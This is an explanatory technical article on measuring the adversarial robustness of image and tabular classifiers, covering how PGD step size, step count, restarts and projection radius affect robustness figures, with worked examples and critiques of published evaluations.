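# Evaluating adversarial robustness against the strongest attack in a grid of PGD settings

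## What a robustness figure measures

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep answering correctly despite such alterations. For image classifiers, researchers usually report it as the percentage of test images that the model still labels correctly under attack. An attack is an algorithm that searches for these alterations. The most common one, projected gradient descent (PGD), has a step size, a number of steps and a few other settings that the evaluator must choose, and a poor choice makes the search miss errors that exist. Readers therefore cannot tell from a high percentage alone whether the model is robust or the search was weak.

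### Adversarial examples and threat models

The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which used GoogLeNet, a neural network that classifies photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Shifting each pixel value of one photograph up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, changed the network's label from "panda" to "gibbon". A viewer cannot see the change to the pixels. Surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprint the picture.

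The shifts caused errors because of their direction. A classifier's loss is a number that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, and Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel in the direction that increases it. In a single unit that adds up n inputs with weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. Random noise mostly cancels out in the same sum. This fits the observation in Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, that classifiers mislabel adversarial images far more often than noisy ones, even where the noise is much larger.

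Computing that gradient requires the network's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model and its defences; in a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights. The threat model states the conditions under which a robustness claim should hold, including what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the panda example, the goal was any wrong label, the capability was a change of at most 0.007 to each pixel value, and the knowledge was complete. A perturbation's size in the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change it makes to any one pixel value. The largest size that the threat model permits is the projection radius, ε, and all the inputs within ε of the original make up the allowed region. A network's robust accuracy under an attack is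 the share of test images that it still labels correctly when the attack is run on every image in the test set.

Carlini and colleagues want evaluations to be white-box, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a defender should not count on the method staying secret. A defense that is robust to an attacker who knows everything is also robust to one who knows less, but the reverse does not follow.

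Many of the published figures concern CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255, which means that no pixel value may move by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models for that combination on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. This threat model is a convention. Carlini and colleagues concede that it does not match what real attackers do, but they defend it because it is exact and because a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report that their best network reached 74% at this radius. They estimated from a small human study that people would score only about 90% on the perturbed images, because roughly a tenth of those images no longer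 fit their original label, so 100% is probably the wrong target.

### The adversarial risk

Ordinary testing estimates a model's average loss on examples from some data distribution. The adversarial risk changes one thing: before the model receives an example, the attacker replaces it with the worst input in the allowed region. Write $f_\theta$ for the model with weights θ, ℓ for the loss, and $N_\varepsilon(x)$ for the allowed region around an image x with correct label y. The definition in Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, is then, in essence,

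$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in N_\varepsilon(x)}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

L is the average, over images, of the highest loss anywhere in each image's allowed region. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, an image's highest loss is 1 exactly when some allowed perturbation makes the model mislabel it. L is then the share of images that an ideal attacker could get the model to mislabel, and 1 − L is the true robust accuracy.

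Because the formula averages across images, it doesn't show how vulnerable the weakest ones are. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) planted weak images in the training set. They mislabelled images that lay close to the boundary between two classes, trained the network, and then tested whether a small perturbation could recover the true label. On a CIFAR-10 network with a standard defence and 1% of such images in its training set, an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images, while the recovery attack succeeded on 91.10% of the planted images whose wrong label the network had learned. The gap gives some idea of how much weakness an average can hide, though 91.10% is not a corrected estimate of the model's risk, because mislabelled images near a boundary are not representative of what it will encounter.

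The inner maximum is the hard part. Trying every possibility is infeasible because a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and at ε = 8/255 each can take up to 17 whole-number values, which makes about 10^3780 candidates for a single test image. Better methods use the network's structure. Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass a positive value on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For any fixed pattern of units on and off, the network is a linear function that a standard solver can handle, but n units allow up to 2^n patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. In practice, their solver could ignore many of the units, and it handled aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 ReLUs each,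 but an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has hundreds of thousands.

Evaluators therefore run an attack instead of computing the maximum. PGD starts from a point in the allowed region, usually a random one, and repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a step leaves the region, PGD moves the input back inside. Kurakin and colleagues introduced the procedure as the "basic iterative method". Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recast it as projected gradient descent on the inner problem above and made it the standard attack. They also warned that evaluators can never be certain a given attack finds the worst example.

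### True risk, surrogate risk and obscurity

Uesato and colleagues turned that warning into a definition. An attack A takes a model, an image and a label and returns one point in the allowed region. The average loss at those points is the surrogate risk,

$$\hat L(\theta,A)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(A(\theta,x,y)),y\big)\Big],$$

and the difference L(θ) − L̂(θ, A) is the model's obscurity to that attack. Papers report the surrogate. The true risk, and with it the obscurity, stays unknown.

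The sign of the difference, though, is certain. For any image, the attack's output lies inside the allowed region, so the loss there is at most the maximum over the region. Averaging over images preserves the inequality, so L̂ ≤ L, and any attack, however crude, gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk. For accuracy, any attack gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy of the images tested. If an attack finds a perturbed image that the model misclassifies, the original is certainly not robust, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on the perturbed version. If the attack fails, either the image is robust or the search missed a perturbation that works.

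When an attack misses adversarial examples that exist, the robustness figure always overstates the model's robustness, and testing on more images doesn't reduce this error. Ordinary test accuracy can be too high or too low, but its error shrinks as the test set grows.

A weak attack can overstate robust accuracy by nearly the whole reported figure. PixelDefend, a defence that uses a generative model to clean each image before classification, kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 when Uesato and colleagues repeated the strongest attack from its original evaluation. Accuracy fell to 10% when they used SPSA, which needs no gradient because it estimates the slope of the loss from the model's outputs at randomly shifted inputs. The earlier attack had therefore overstated the defence's robust accuracy by at least 65 percentage points. A denoising defence on ImageNet fell from 75% to 0% under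 plain PGD. The original evaluation had built its adversarial images against the undefended network and then tested them on the defended one, whereas Uesato and colleagues ran PGD through the denoiser and classifier together.

### Certified bounds

An attack searches the allowed region for a high loss, whereas a certification method computes a certified bound, a value that the loss provably cannot exceed anywhere in that region. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) state in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that the loss an attack finds is at most the true worst-case loss, which is at most the certified bound.

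Interval bound propagation is a simple way to get such a bound. It replaces each pixel value with the range from ε below it to ε above it and passes these ranges through the network layer by layer. The final ranges contain every output that an allowed input can produce, along with some that none can. If the lowest score in the correct class's range is higher than the highest score in every other class's range, no perturbation in the region can change the predicted label. The share of images that pass this test is the certified accuracy, which is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses it as the ceiling on what complete verification could certify.

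As Jung and Szyller note, one counterexample inside a certified region refutes the certificate. But a single adversarial image cannot refute a reported robust accuracy of 50%, because that figure already means that half the images fail. Only a better attack on the whole test set can show that the figure was too high.

One reason certificates have not displaced attacks is the computation they require. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), certification methods that work from a model's weights are typically limited to smaller models of known architecture. Smoothing, which has the model classify many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the majority vote, scales to large models but needs a great many runs to reach high confidence. The other reason is that certificates can understate a model's robustness. Melis and colleagues observe that the networks with the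 best accuracy under attack are generally difficult to certify, so a low certified figure may reflect the limits of the method more than the weakness of the model.

### Gradient masking

PGD can miss adversarial inputs because its user stopped it too early or because the model's gradients are useless to an attack. The second problem is called gradient masking. In an extreme case, rounding the model's output probabilities to 0 or 1 makes the loss flat almost everywhere, so the gradient there is zero, but the same adversarial examples still fool the model.

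In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a certificate, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Some of the seven contained operations that have no usable derivative, some added randomness at test time, and some ran computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded on the way back. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, each within its stated threat model. When a preprocessing step had no derivative, they ran it normally in the forward direction and computed the gradient as though the step had returned its input unchanged.

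Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of gradient masking, such as one-step attacks beating iterative ones, black-box attacks beating white-box ones, or random sampling finding errors that the gradient search misses. Masking is also likely if an attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails, or if a larger radius does not raise the success rate. Many later papers treated the list as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that it cannot be one, because some masked models show none of the usual signs. Athalye and colleagues had themselves cautioned that the list might not cover every case. Every PGD setting follows the same gradient, so on a masked model all of them can fail together.

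### Adversarial training, and three figures for one network

Adversarial training has stood up to this scrutiny better than most defences. It involves training a model on inputs that an attack has perturbed, paired with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack on handwritten digits and cut the error rate on adversarial inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD instead. At each training step, they attacked the current batch of images and then adjusted the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, which approximately minimises L(θ).

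Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masking in that defence. Uesato and colleagues did not expect any either, but a network could in principle learn to mask its gradients during training, so they checked with SPSA. The network kept 51% accuracy against SPSA and 47% against the gradient-based attack, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of all images. They called the result "far from conclusive", but it is decent evidence that the gradient of such a network gives an attack a useful direction.

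Even when the gradient is sound, the evaluator must still choose which attack settings the reported figure should come from, and the choice affects the result. Mądry and colleagues attacked one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network several times, always with full access and a radius of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps (the number used in training), and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Because the weights and threat model stayed the same, all three figures under attack are valid upper bounds on the network's unknown accuracy against the strongest possible attack within that threat model.

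## How step size, step count and restarts change the attack

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the 7-step and 20-step attacks on the CIFAR-10 network used the same step size and update rule. Twenty steps can still move an image further than seven, and the formula for a single step gives the difference.

### One iteration

Let $x$ be the original image, $x_t$ the image after t steps, and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at $x_t$. The step size α sets how far one step goes, and Π stands for projection, which moves a point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For the ℓ∞ norm, the update is

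$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)\big),$$

where the sign is +1, −1 or 0 for each pixel separately. The ℓ2 norm measures a perturbation by its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Its update divides the gradient by the gradient's own length:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert_2}\Big).$$

Each formula gives the step of size α that increases the loss most, provided the loss is roughly linear nearby. Under the ℓ∞ norm, α limits each pixel's change separately, so every pixel changes by the full α. Under the ℓ2 norm, α limits the length of the whole step, so the pixels with the largest gradients change most.

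Suppose an image has three pixels with original values 100, 150 and 200, and the attack uses a radius of 8 and a step size of 2. Earlier steps have moved the pixels to 107, 147 and 200, where the gradient is (0.03, −0.04, 0.12). The ℓ∞ rule uses only the gradient's signs and moves each pixel by 2, to 109, 145 and 202. The first pixel is now 9 above its original value, so projection cuts it back to 108. The ℓ2 rule divides the gradient by its length, 0.13, and multiplies by 2, which changes the pixels by 0.46, −0.62 and 1.85. The total perturbation now has length 8.49, so projection shrinks it to 8, leaving the pixels about 7.0 above, 3.4 below and 1.7 above their original values.

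The overall size of the gradient cancels out of both updates, so a network with gradients a hundred times smaller gets steps of the same length. An evaluator can therefore calculate, before running an attack, how far it can move the input. Mądry and colleagues used the sign partly because it makes the step size easier to choose.

### How far a run can travel

An ℓ∞ step changes each pixel by at most α, so K steps change it by at most Kα. The allowed range for a pixel is 2ε wide, from ε below the original value to ε above it. For PGD's random start, *Torchattacks* (2020), which describes a library of attacks, gives the standard recipe: add to each pixel a number drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. A pixel can therefore start at one end of its range when the highest loss lies at the other end. For a run to be able to get from any start to any point in the region, it needs

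$$K\alpha\ge 2\varepsilon.$$

A run that starts at the original image needs only Kα ≥ ε. Either way, this is a minimum, because a pixel moves the full distance Kα only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step.

A common default for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, takes too few steps of too small a size to move every pixel across its allowed range. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 at a radius of 0.3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. On the 0-to-255 scale, that is a step size of 2.55 and a radius of 76.5. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) calls this the default and judges it suboptimal. Forty steps can move a pixel by at most 102, but the allowed range is 153 wide, so a pixel that starts at one end stops at least 51 short of the other. With a uniform random start, each pixel has a one-in-three chance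 of starting too far from a given end to reach it.

The shortfall matters little on most of an MNIST image. Most pixels are pure black, and because values cannot go below 0, their allowed range runs only from 0 to 76.5, which 40 steps can easily cross. Only grey pixels with original values between 25.5 and 229.5 have a range wider than 102, and they lie mostly along the edges of the strokes. Lack of reach can therefore account for only part of the default's weakness, and the default may still miss errors for other reasons.

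On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 at a radius ε of 8. Seven steps cover at most 14 units, just short of the 16-unit (2ε) width of the allowed range, while twenty steps can cover 40. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, compared step sizes from ε down to ε/75 in runs of 150 steps. At the smallest step size, a run can cover exactly 2ε.

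Assuming that PGD travels in a straight line can make the step size too small. The experiments in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) needed perturbations of the full permitted size, but with some standard step sizes PGD never reached that size, so the effective radius was well below the stated one. The experiments therefore used a step size chosen as though the perturbation moved like a random walk. After T steps of length α, a random walk is typically about α√T from its start, so under the ℓ2 norm α has to be about ε/√T to reach the boundary from the original image. For 100 steps, that is ε/10, ten times the step size that a straight path would need.

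### When PGD lost to a single step

An attack that is too short can look weaker than a much cruder one. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) studied small neural networks that detect phishing web addresses and network intrusions from numerical features, each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. They scored each attack by averaging the network's accuracy over radii ε from 0 to 0.30, so a lower score means a stronger attack. In their earlier work, PGD had scored as weaker than the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, which moves every feature by the full ε at once. Reviewers found this odd, because PGD makes the same kind of move in smaller steps and can correct its direction along the way.

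Rajhans and Khawarev then kept PGD at ten steps and varied the step size. On the intrusion data, they obtained these scores:

| Attack | Furthest a feature can move | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step of ε | ε | 0.713 |
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD, α = 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

If their runs started from the original input, PGD had to be able to move each feature by 0.30 to cover the largest radius. Only the two largest step sizes allow that, and they are the only two that beat the one-step attack. At their default step size of 0.01, no feature could move by more than 0.10. Six of their ten radii are larger than that, so at those six the attack could cover only a third to three quarters of the stated radius.

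The paper explains this differently, and its explanation depends on an arithmetic error. Rajhans and Khawarev write that ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.30, when they add up to 0.10. They also describe 0.01 as the largest radius divided by the number of steps, which is actually 0.03. They conclude that PGD is weak at small radii, where repeated projection keeps it away from the boundary, and regains its strength at large ones. But projection puts it on the boundary. At a radius of 0.033, four steps in one direction move a feature by 0.04, and projection brings it back to 0.033. Ten steps are more than enough to reach the boundary at small radii but too few at large ones.

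Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.10, which would fall short of a radius of 0.30 on photographs too. This also undermines their view that the effect is specific to rescaled tabular data. They recommend a step size of ε/K for each radius. That would be an improvement, but K steps of that size only just reach the boundary, so a feature ends short of it if its gradient changes sign even once. At the largest radius, the strongest setting they tested had a step size more than three times ε/K.

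Athalye and colleagues also list a one-step attack beating an iterative one as a symptom of gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues treat it first as a sign that the iterative attack is incorrect. The intrusion results are a good reason to check the reach, which takes one multiplication, before suspecting the model.

### Oscillation, and which point to keep

Larger steps let the attack travel farther, but they can jump over the inputs that the model gets wrong. For example, suppose a model takes a single number, z, as input. The original value is 0 and the radius is 1, so the attack may use any value from −1 to 1. The loss is 1 − |z − 0.3|, which peaks at z = 0.3, and the model is wrong only when z is between 0.2 and 0.4.

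With a step size of 1, the attack moves from 0 to 1. The slope at 1 points back towards the peak, so the next step returns to 0, and the attack keeps alternating between these two points. It satisfies the reach condition but never finds the error. Ten steps of 0.01 go in the right direction but only reach 0.1.

With a step size of 0.25, the attack succeeds on its first step, which lands on 0.25, where the model is wrong. Because 0.25 is still below the peak, the attack continues to 0.5, where the model is right, then alternates between the two points. After ten steps it is at 0.5, so an evaluator who tests only the last point records a failed attack, although five of the ten points fooled the model. With nine or eleven steps, the same evaluator would have recorded a success.

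With a fixed step size α, the attack cannot settle on a peak unless a step happens to land on it. It ends up alternating between two points α apart, one on either side of the peak. On an image, thousands of pixels can do this at once, each around its own turning point. The usual remedy is to keep the best point found during the run. Smaller steps reduce the oscillation but also limit how far the attack can move in a given number of steps, so some attacks start with large steps and reduce them automatically.

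The "best" point should be one that the model mislabels, or the one with the highest loss if it mislabels none. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. With ten classes, a loss above 2.30 guarantees an error, because the correct class then has a probability below 10% and some other class must have more. Mosbach and colleagues mark this threshold in their plots. A loss below 0.69 rules out an error, because the correct class has a probability above 50%. Between these two values, the label can be right or wrong. If the model gives 45% to the correct class and 55% to one rival, the loss is 0.80 and the label is wrong. If it gives 22% to the correct class and splits the rest evenly among the other nine, the loss is 1.51 and the label is right. An attack that saved only the point with the highest loss would keep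 the second point and discard the first, even though only the first is mislabelled.

On real networks, step size can matter a good deal even when the attack has enough steps to cross the allowed region. Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 defence for which an earlier paper had claimed 31.4% accuracy at a radius ε of 8/255. Ordinary PGD left accuracy at 90.2% with a step size of either ε/10 or ε/2. Croce and Hein then divided the network's outputs by a million, which changes none of its predictions but keeps the gradient from rounding to zero. Accuracy fell to 12.9% with steps of ε/10 and to 2.5% with steps of ε/2. Their PGD runs generally had 150 steps, enough to cross the region several times at either size. A more likely explanation for the gap than too little distance covered is that longer steps carried the attack past small local peaks in the loss where shorter ones got stuck.

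No single fraction of ε is the best step size in every case. Croce and Hein compared step sizes across several networks and radii and found that ε/10 did best on average for the ℓ∞ norm and ε/4 for the ℓ2 norm. But ε/10 was a poor choice for the ℓ∞ attack on the rescaled defence.

### Restarts

A restart runs the same attack again from a new random point. In the one-dimensional example, restarts make all the bad settings more likely to find an error. With a step size of 1, a run succeeds if it starts between 0.2 and 0.4, where the errors are, or between −0.8 and −0.6, where its first step takes it into that range. These starting points make up a fifth of the region, so one random run finds an error with probability 20%, and ten runs find at least one with probability 89%. Ten steps of 0.01 also succeed from a fifth of the starting points, those between 0.1 and 0.5. With a step size of 0.25,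 one run succeeds with probability 80%, and at least one of three runs succeeds with probability over 99%.

If one run breaks an image with probability p, then r independent runs break it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^r. A few runs will usually break an image with p = 50%, but 100 runs fail to break an image with p = 1% more than a third of the time.

How often such stubborn images occur depends on the model. Mądry and colleagues took five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the region, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. They inferred that other attacks using only gradients were unlikely to do much better. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the losses from 10,000 restarts on a network trained with a different defence, and found images for which PGD reached a high loss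 from only a small fraction of the starting points. Evaluators therefore need to check whether the losses are concentrated for each network they test.

Croce and Hein's results show both patterns. All the networks in the table below were adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. The last column gives the result of FAB, Croce and Hein's own attack, which searches for the closest misclassified point instead of maximizing the loss.

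| Data, norm and radius | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 10 runs | PGD, 100 runs | FAB, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 91.3% | 88.3% | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.35 | 32.1% | 19.3% | 13.8% | 23.8% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 3 | 59.8% | 29.6% | 13.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 30.5% | 30.0% | 29.6% | 23.3% |

On MNIST under the ℓ2 norm, a hundred PGD runs cut the accuracy by 46 points and still left it too high. The CIFAR-10 row is more worrying for an evaluator. FAB reduced the network's accuracy to 23.3%, so at least 6.3% of the images had errors that all hundred PGD runs missed. With only the PGD figures, an evaluator would see that a hundred runs removed just 0.9 points, which suggests that the search had found nearly everything. Restarts change where the search begins, but every run still follows the gradient of the same loss with the same step size. If that combination leads away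 from an error, repeating it helps very little.

An image counts as robust only if it survives every run, so averaging the accuracy of separate runs would give too high a figure. SecML-Torch's *Restarts and Ensembles*, a tutorial for an attack library, shows how to compute accuracy across runs and how to keep the highest-loss version of each image. Its example can't show any benefit from combining runs, because a single run already reduces the undefended network's accuracy to 0% on the 20 test images.

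### Restarts or more steps

Each step requires one gradient, so r restarts of K steps each take Kr gradients per image. With 1,000 gradients, an evaluator could run PGD once for 1,000 steps or fifty times for 20 steps each. To meet the reach condition, a run needs at least 8 steps at a step size of ε/4, or at least 20 at ε/10. Beyond that minimum, extra steps are worthwhile while the loss is still rising. Once the loss levels off, it is usually better to use the remaining gradients on a new starting point.

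Results on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network allow a rough comparison of longer runs and restarts. One run of 40 steps left 93.2% accuracy. Lengthening the run to 100 steps lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, to 91.8%, and took 60 more gradients per image. Keeping 40 steps but running PGD 20 times lowered it by 2.8 points, to 90.4%, and took 760 more. Doing both lowered it by 3.9 points, to 89.3%. This is almost the sum of the two separate drops, which suggests that extra steps and extra starts mostly broke different images. The comparison does not use equal numbers of gradients. Also, 40 steps could not always move grey pixels across their full allowed range, which probably made lengthening the run look especially effective for the added computation.

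An evaluator can also save a lot of compute by dropping each image as soon as any run breaks it. Later restarts then attack only the remaining images, and the final figure is just as accurate.

### Testing for convergence

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success rate against the number of steps, at least for a few inputs. If the curve doesn't level off, the attack needs more steps. A quicker test is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack succeeds on more images. They also advise trying other step sizes, and starting from random points at least once to see whether the result changes. They note that ten or more random starts have worked in the past.

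Carlini and colleagues' rule of thumb, that the number of steps grows with the radius and shrinks as the step size grows, follows from the reach condition K ≥ 2ε/α. This condition gives only a minimum. At a radius of 8/255 with steps of 1/255, it requires 16 steps, whereas they say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000, and they mention cases that took a million. They also reject the objection that a long attack is unrealistic, because there are few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

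*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), also by Croce and Hein, points out that judging an attack by its step count alone doesn't work either. In the one-dimensional example with a step size of 1, doubling ten steps to twenty changes nothing, because the run keeps alternating between 0 and 1. The attack passes the doubling test but still misses the error, which only a different step size or starting point would reveal. With a step size of 0.01, twenty steps stop at 0.2, at the edge of the errors, so the success rate still hasn't changed. But the loss has risen from 0.8 to 0.9, so plotting it as well as the success rate would show that the attack is still making progress.

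If the loss jumps up and down between steps instead of climbing, Carlini and colleagues suggest a smaller step size. Loss curves are easy to over-read when used for more than such checks on the search. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD runs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. One network had been adversarially trained at a radius of 0.1 and another at 0.2. When Durgule attacked both at 0.1, their average losses climbed and levelled off in much the same way, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Yet their robust accuracies at a radius of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that networks with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness.

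However, the comparison mixes two radii. At 0.1, where Durgule measured the losses, the two networks had robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%, about as close as the curves suggest. The experiment supports a narrower point, that an attack's loss curve can clearly level off at one radius without indicating how the network will do at a larger one. Durgule found that the step at which each image first failed separated the networks more clearly than the average loss did. Recording that step takes little extra work and helps in choosing K, because images still failing for the first time near the last step are a sign that the run ended too soon.

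## Why the projection radius is treated differently

The projection radius ε enters the PGD update through the projection Π. Changing ε changes which images count as adversarial, so an evaluator can't tune it like the step size and the step count, even though all three are parameters set in the code.

### Projection step by step

The perturbation δ is the perturbed image minus the original. Suppose an image has two pixels with values between 0 and 1, the radius is 0.25, and a step has taken δ to (0.3, 0.4).

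Under the ℓ∞ norm, PGD clips each coordinate separately to the range from −0.25 to 0.25, which gives (0.25, 0.25). Under the ℓ2 norm, the length of δ is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. This is twice the radius, so PGD halves both coordinates and gets (0.15, 0.20). In general,

$$\delta_i \leftarrow \min\big(\varepsilon,\max(-\varepsilon,\delta_i)\big)\ \ (\ell_\infty),\qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta\cdot\min\big(1,\varepsilon/\lVert\delta\rVert_2\big)\ \ (\ell_2).$$

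The result also has to be a valid image, so *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual practice of clipping pixel values to between 0 and 1 after each projection. Clipping can't push the image back out of the allowed region. The original value already lies between 0 and 1, so if a perturbed value overshoots either limit, clipping moves it towards the original. No pixel's change gets larger, so neither norm can grow.

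Under the ℓ2 norm, clipping can leave some of the radius unused. If the original pixels are 0.9 and 0.5, the projected perturbation (0.15, 0.20) changes them to 1.05 and 0.70. Clipping reduces the first to 1, so the perturbation becomes (0.10, 0.20), with length 0.224. The nearest point that satisfies both limits is about (0.10, 0.23), which uses the full 0.25. Later steps can usually recover the difference. Under the ℓ∞ norm, clipping twice gives the nearest valid point because both limits apply to each pixel separately.

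### The radius belongs to the threat model

Step size and step count control how an attacker searches for an adversarial image. The attacker may set them to anything, and the choice doesn't affect whether the image is valid. The projection radius limits how far the image may be from the original. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence whose designers claim it is robust to ℓ2 perturbations of length up to 1.5. Someone who fools it with a larger perturbation may have shown that it has little practical use, but has not broken it, because the designers never claimed it would resist such perturbations.

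The radius also has a predictable effect on the right answer. If r is smaller than R, every image within r of the original is also within R, so

$$\max_{x'\in N_r(x)}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\ \le\ \max_{x'\in N_R(x)}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big).$$

As the radius grows, therefore, the adversarial risk cannot fall and the true robust accuracy cannot rise. If an evaluator put radii of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 into a grid and reported the worst result, it would be the one at 8/255, provided the attack worked.

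If the model does worse at a smaller radius than at a larger one, the search has failed at the larger one. This can easily happen when the step size is set as a fraction of the radius. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the original value was 0 and the model was wrong only between 0.2 and 0.4. If the step size equals the radius, then at a radius of 0.3 the first step lands on 0.3 and finds the error. At a radius of 1, the attack alternates between 1 and 0, as before, and misses the error even though 0.3 is well within the radius.

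A claim about radius r may use points found at any radius up to r, but none that lie beyond it. An image that fails at 4/255 therefore also fails at 8/255, even if the run at 8/255 found nothing. Carrying failures up to larger radii corrects the figure but hides evidence that the larger-radius search was weak, so evaluators should look at the raw results first.

### Accuracy as a function of the radius

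Results for different radii belong on a curve. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define it through the distance from each image to its nearest adversarial example, $d^\star(x)$. The true robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test images that are farther than ε from an error:

$$\rho^\star(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[d^\star(x)>\varepsilon\big],$$

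where D is the test set and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. As ε grows, fewer images satisfy the condition, so the curve can only fall or stay level. An attack finds some adversarial example at a distance of at least $d^\star(x)$, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one at every radius.

Some attacks, such as FAB, search directly for the closest error. Carlini and colleagues point out that one run of such an attack gives the whole curve of accuracy against radius, because the evaluator can sort the images by distance. PGD needs a separate run for each radius or a binary search on each image. The binary search halves the radius after a success and raises it after a failure. Six halvings narrow a range of 16/255 to 0.25/255.

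Carlini and colleagues recommend checking the curve for the two signs of masking that concern the radius: a success rate that does not rise with it, and an unlimited attack that sometimes fails. An unlimited attack can always succeed, if only by turning the image into a real member of another class, so the curve should extend far enough to show accuracy reaching zero. They also give two limits on what any defence can achieve:

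- At a large enough radius, accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image into the same plain grey one. The model gives that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time.
- On MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is below 9, so nobody can credibly claim robustness beyond that.

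For attacks with no limit on perturbation size, they recommend reporting the mean or median distance to an adversarial example, since the success rate should be 100% for every model.

The reach condition requires the step size or the step count to grow with the radius. An evaluator who keeps the same settings for the entire curve uses a weaker search at the largest radii and may mistake the result for robustness.

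*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports the expected fall in accuracy to zero as the projection radius grows. Under 20-step PGD, its defence's accuracy is 43.65% at 8/255, 10.70% at 16/255, 0.49% at 32/255 and 0% at 64/255. The paper concludes, partly from these results, that the defence does not mask its gradients.

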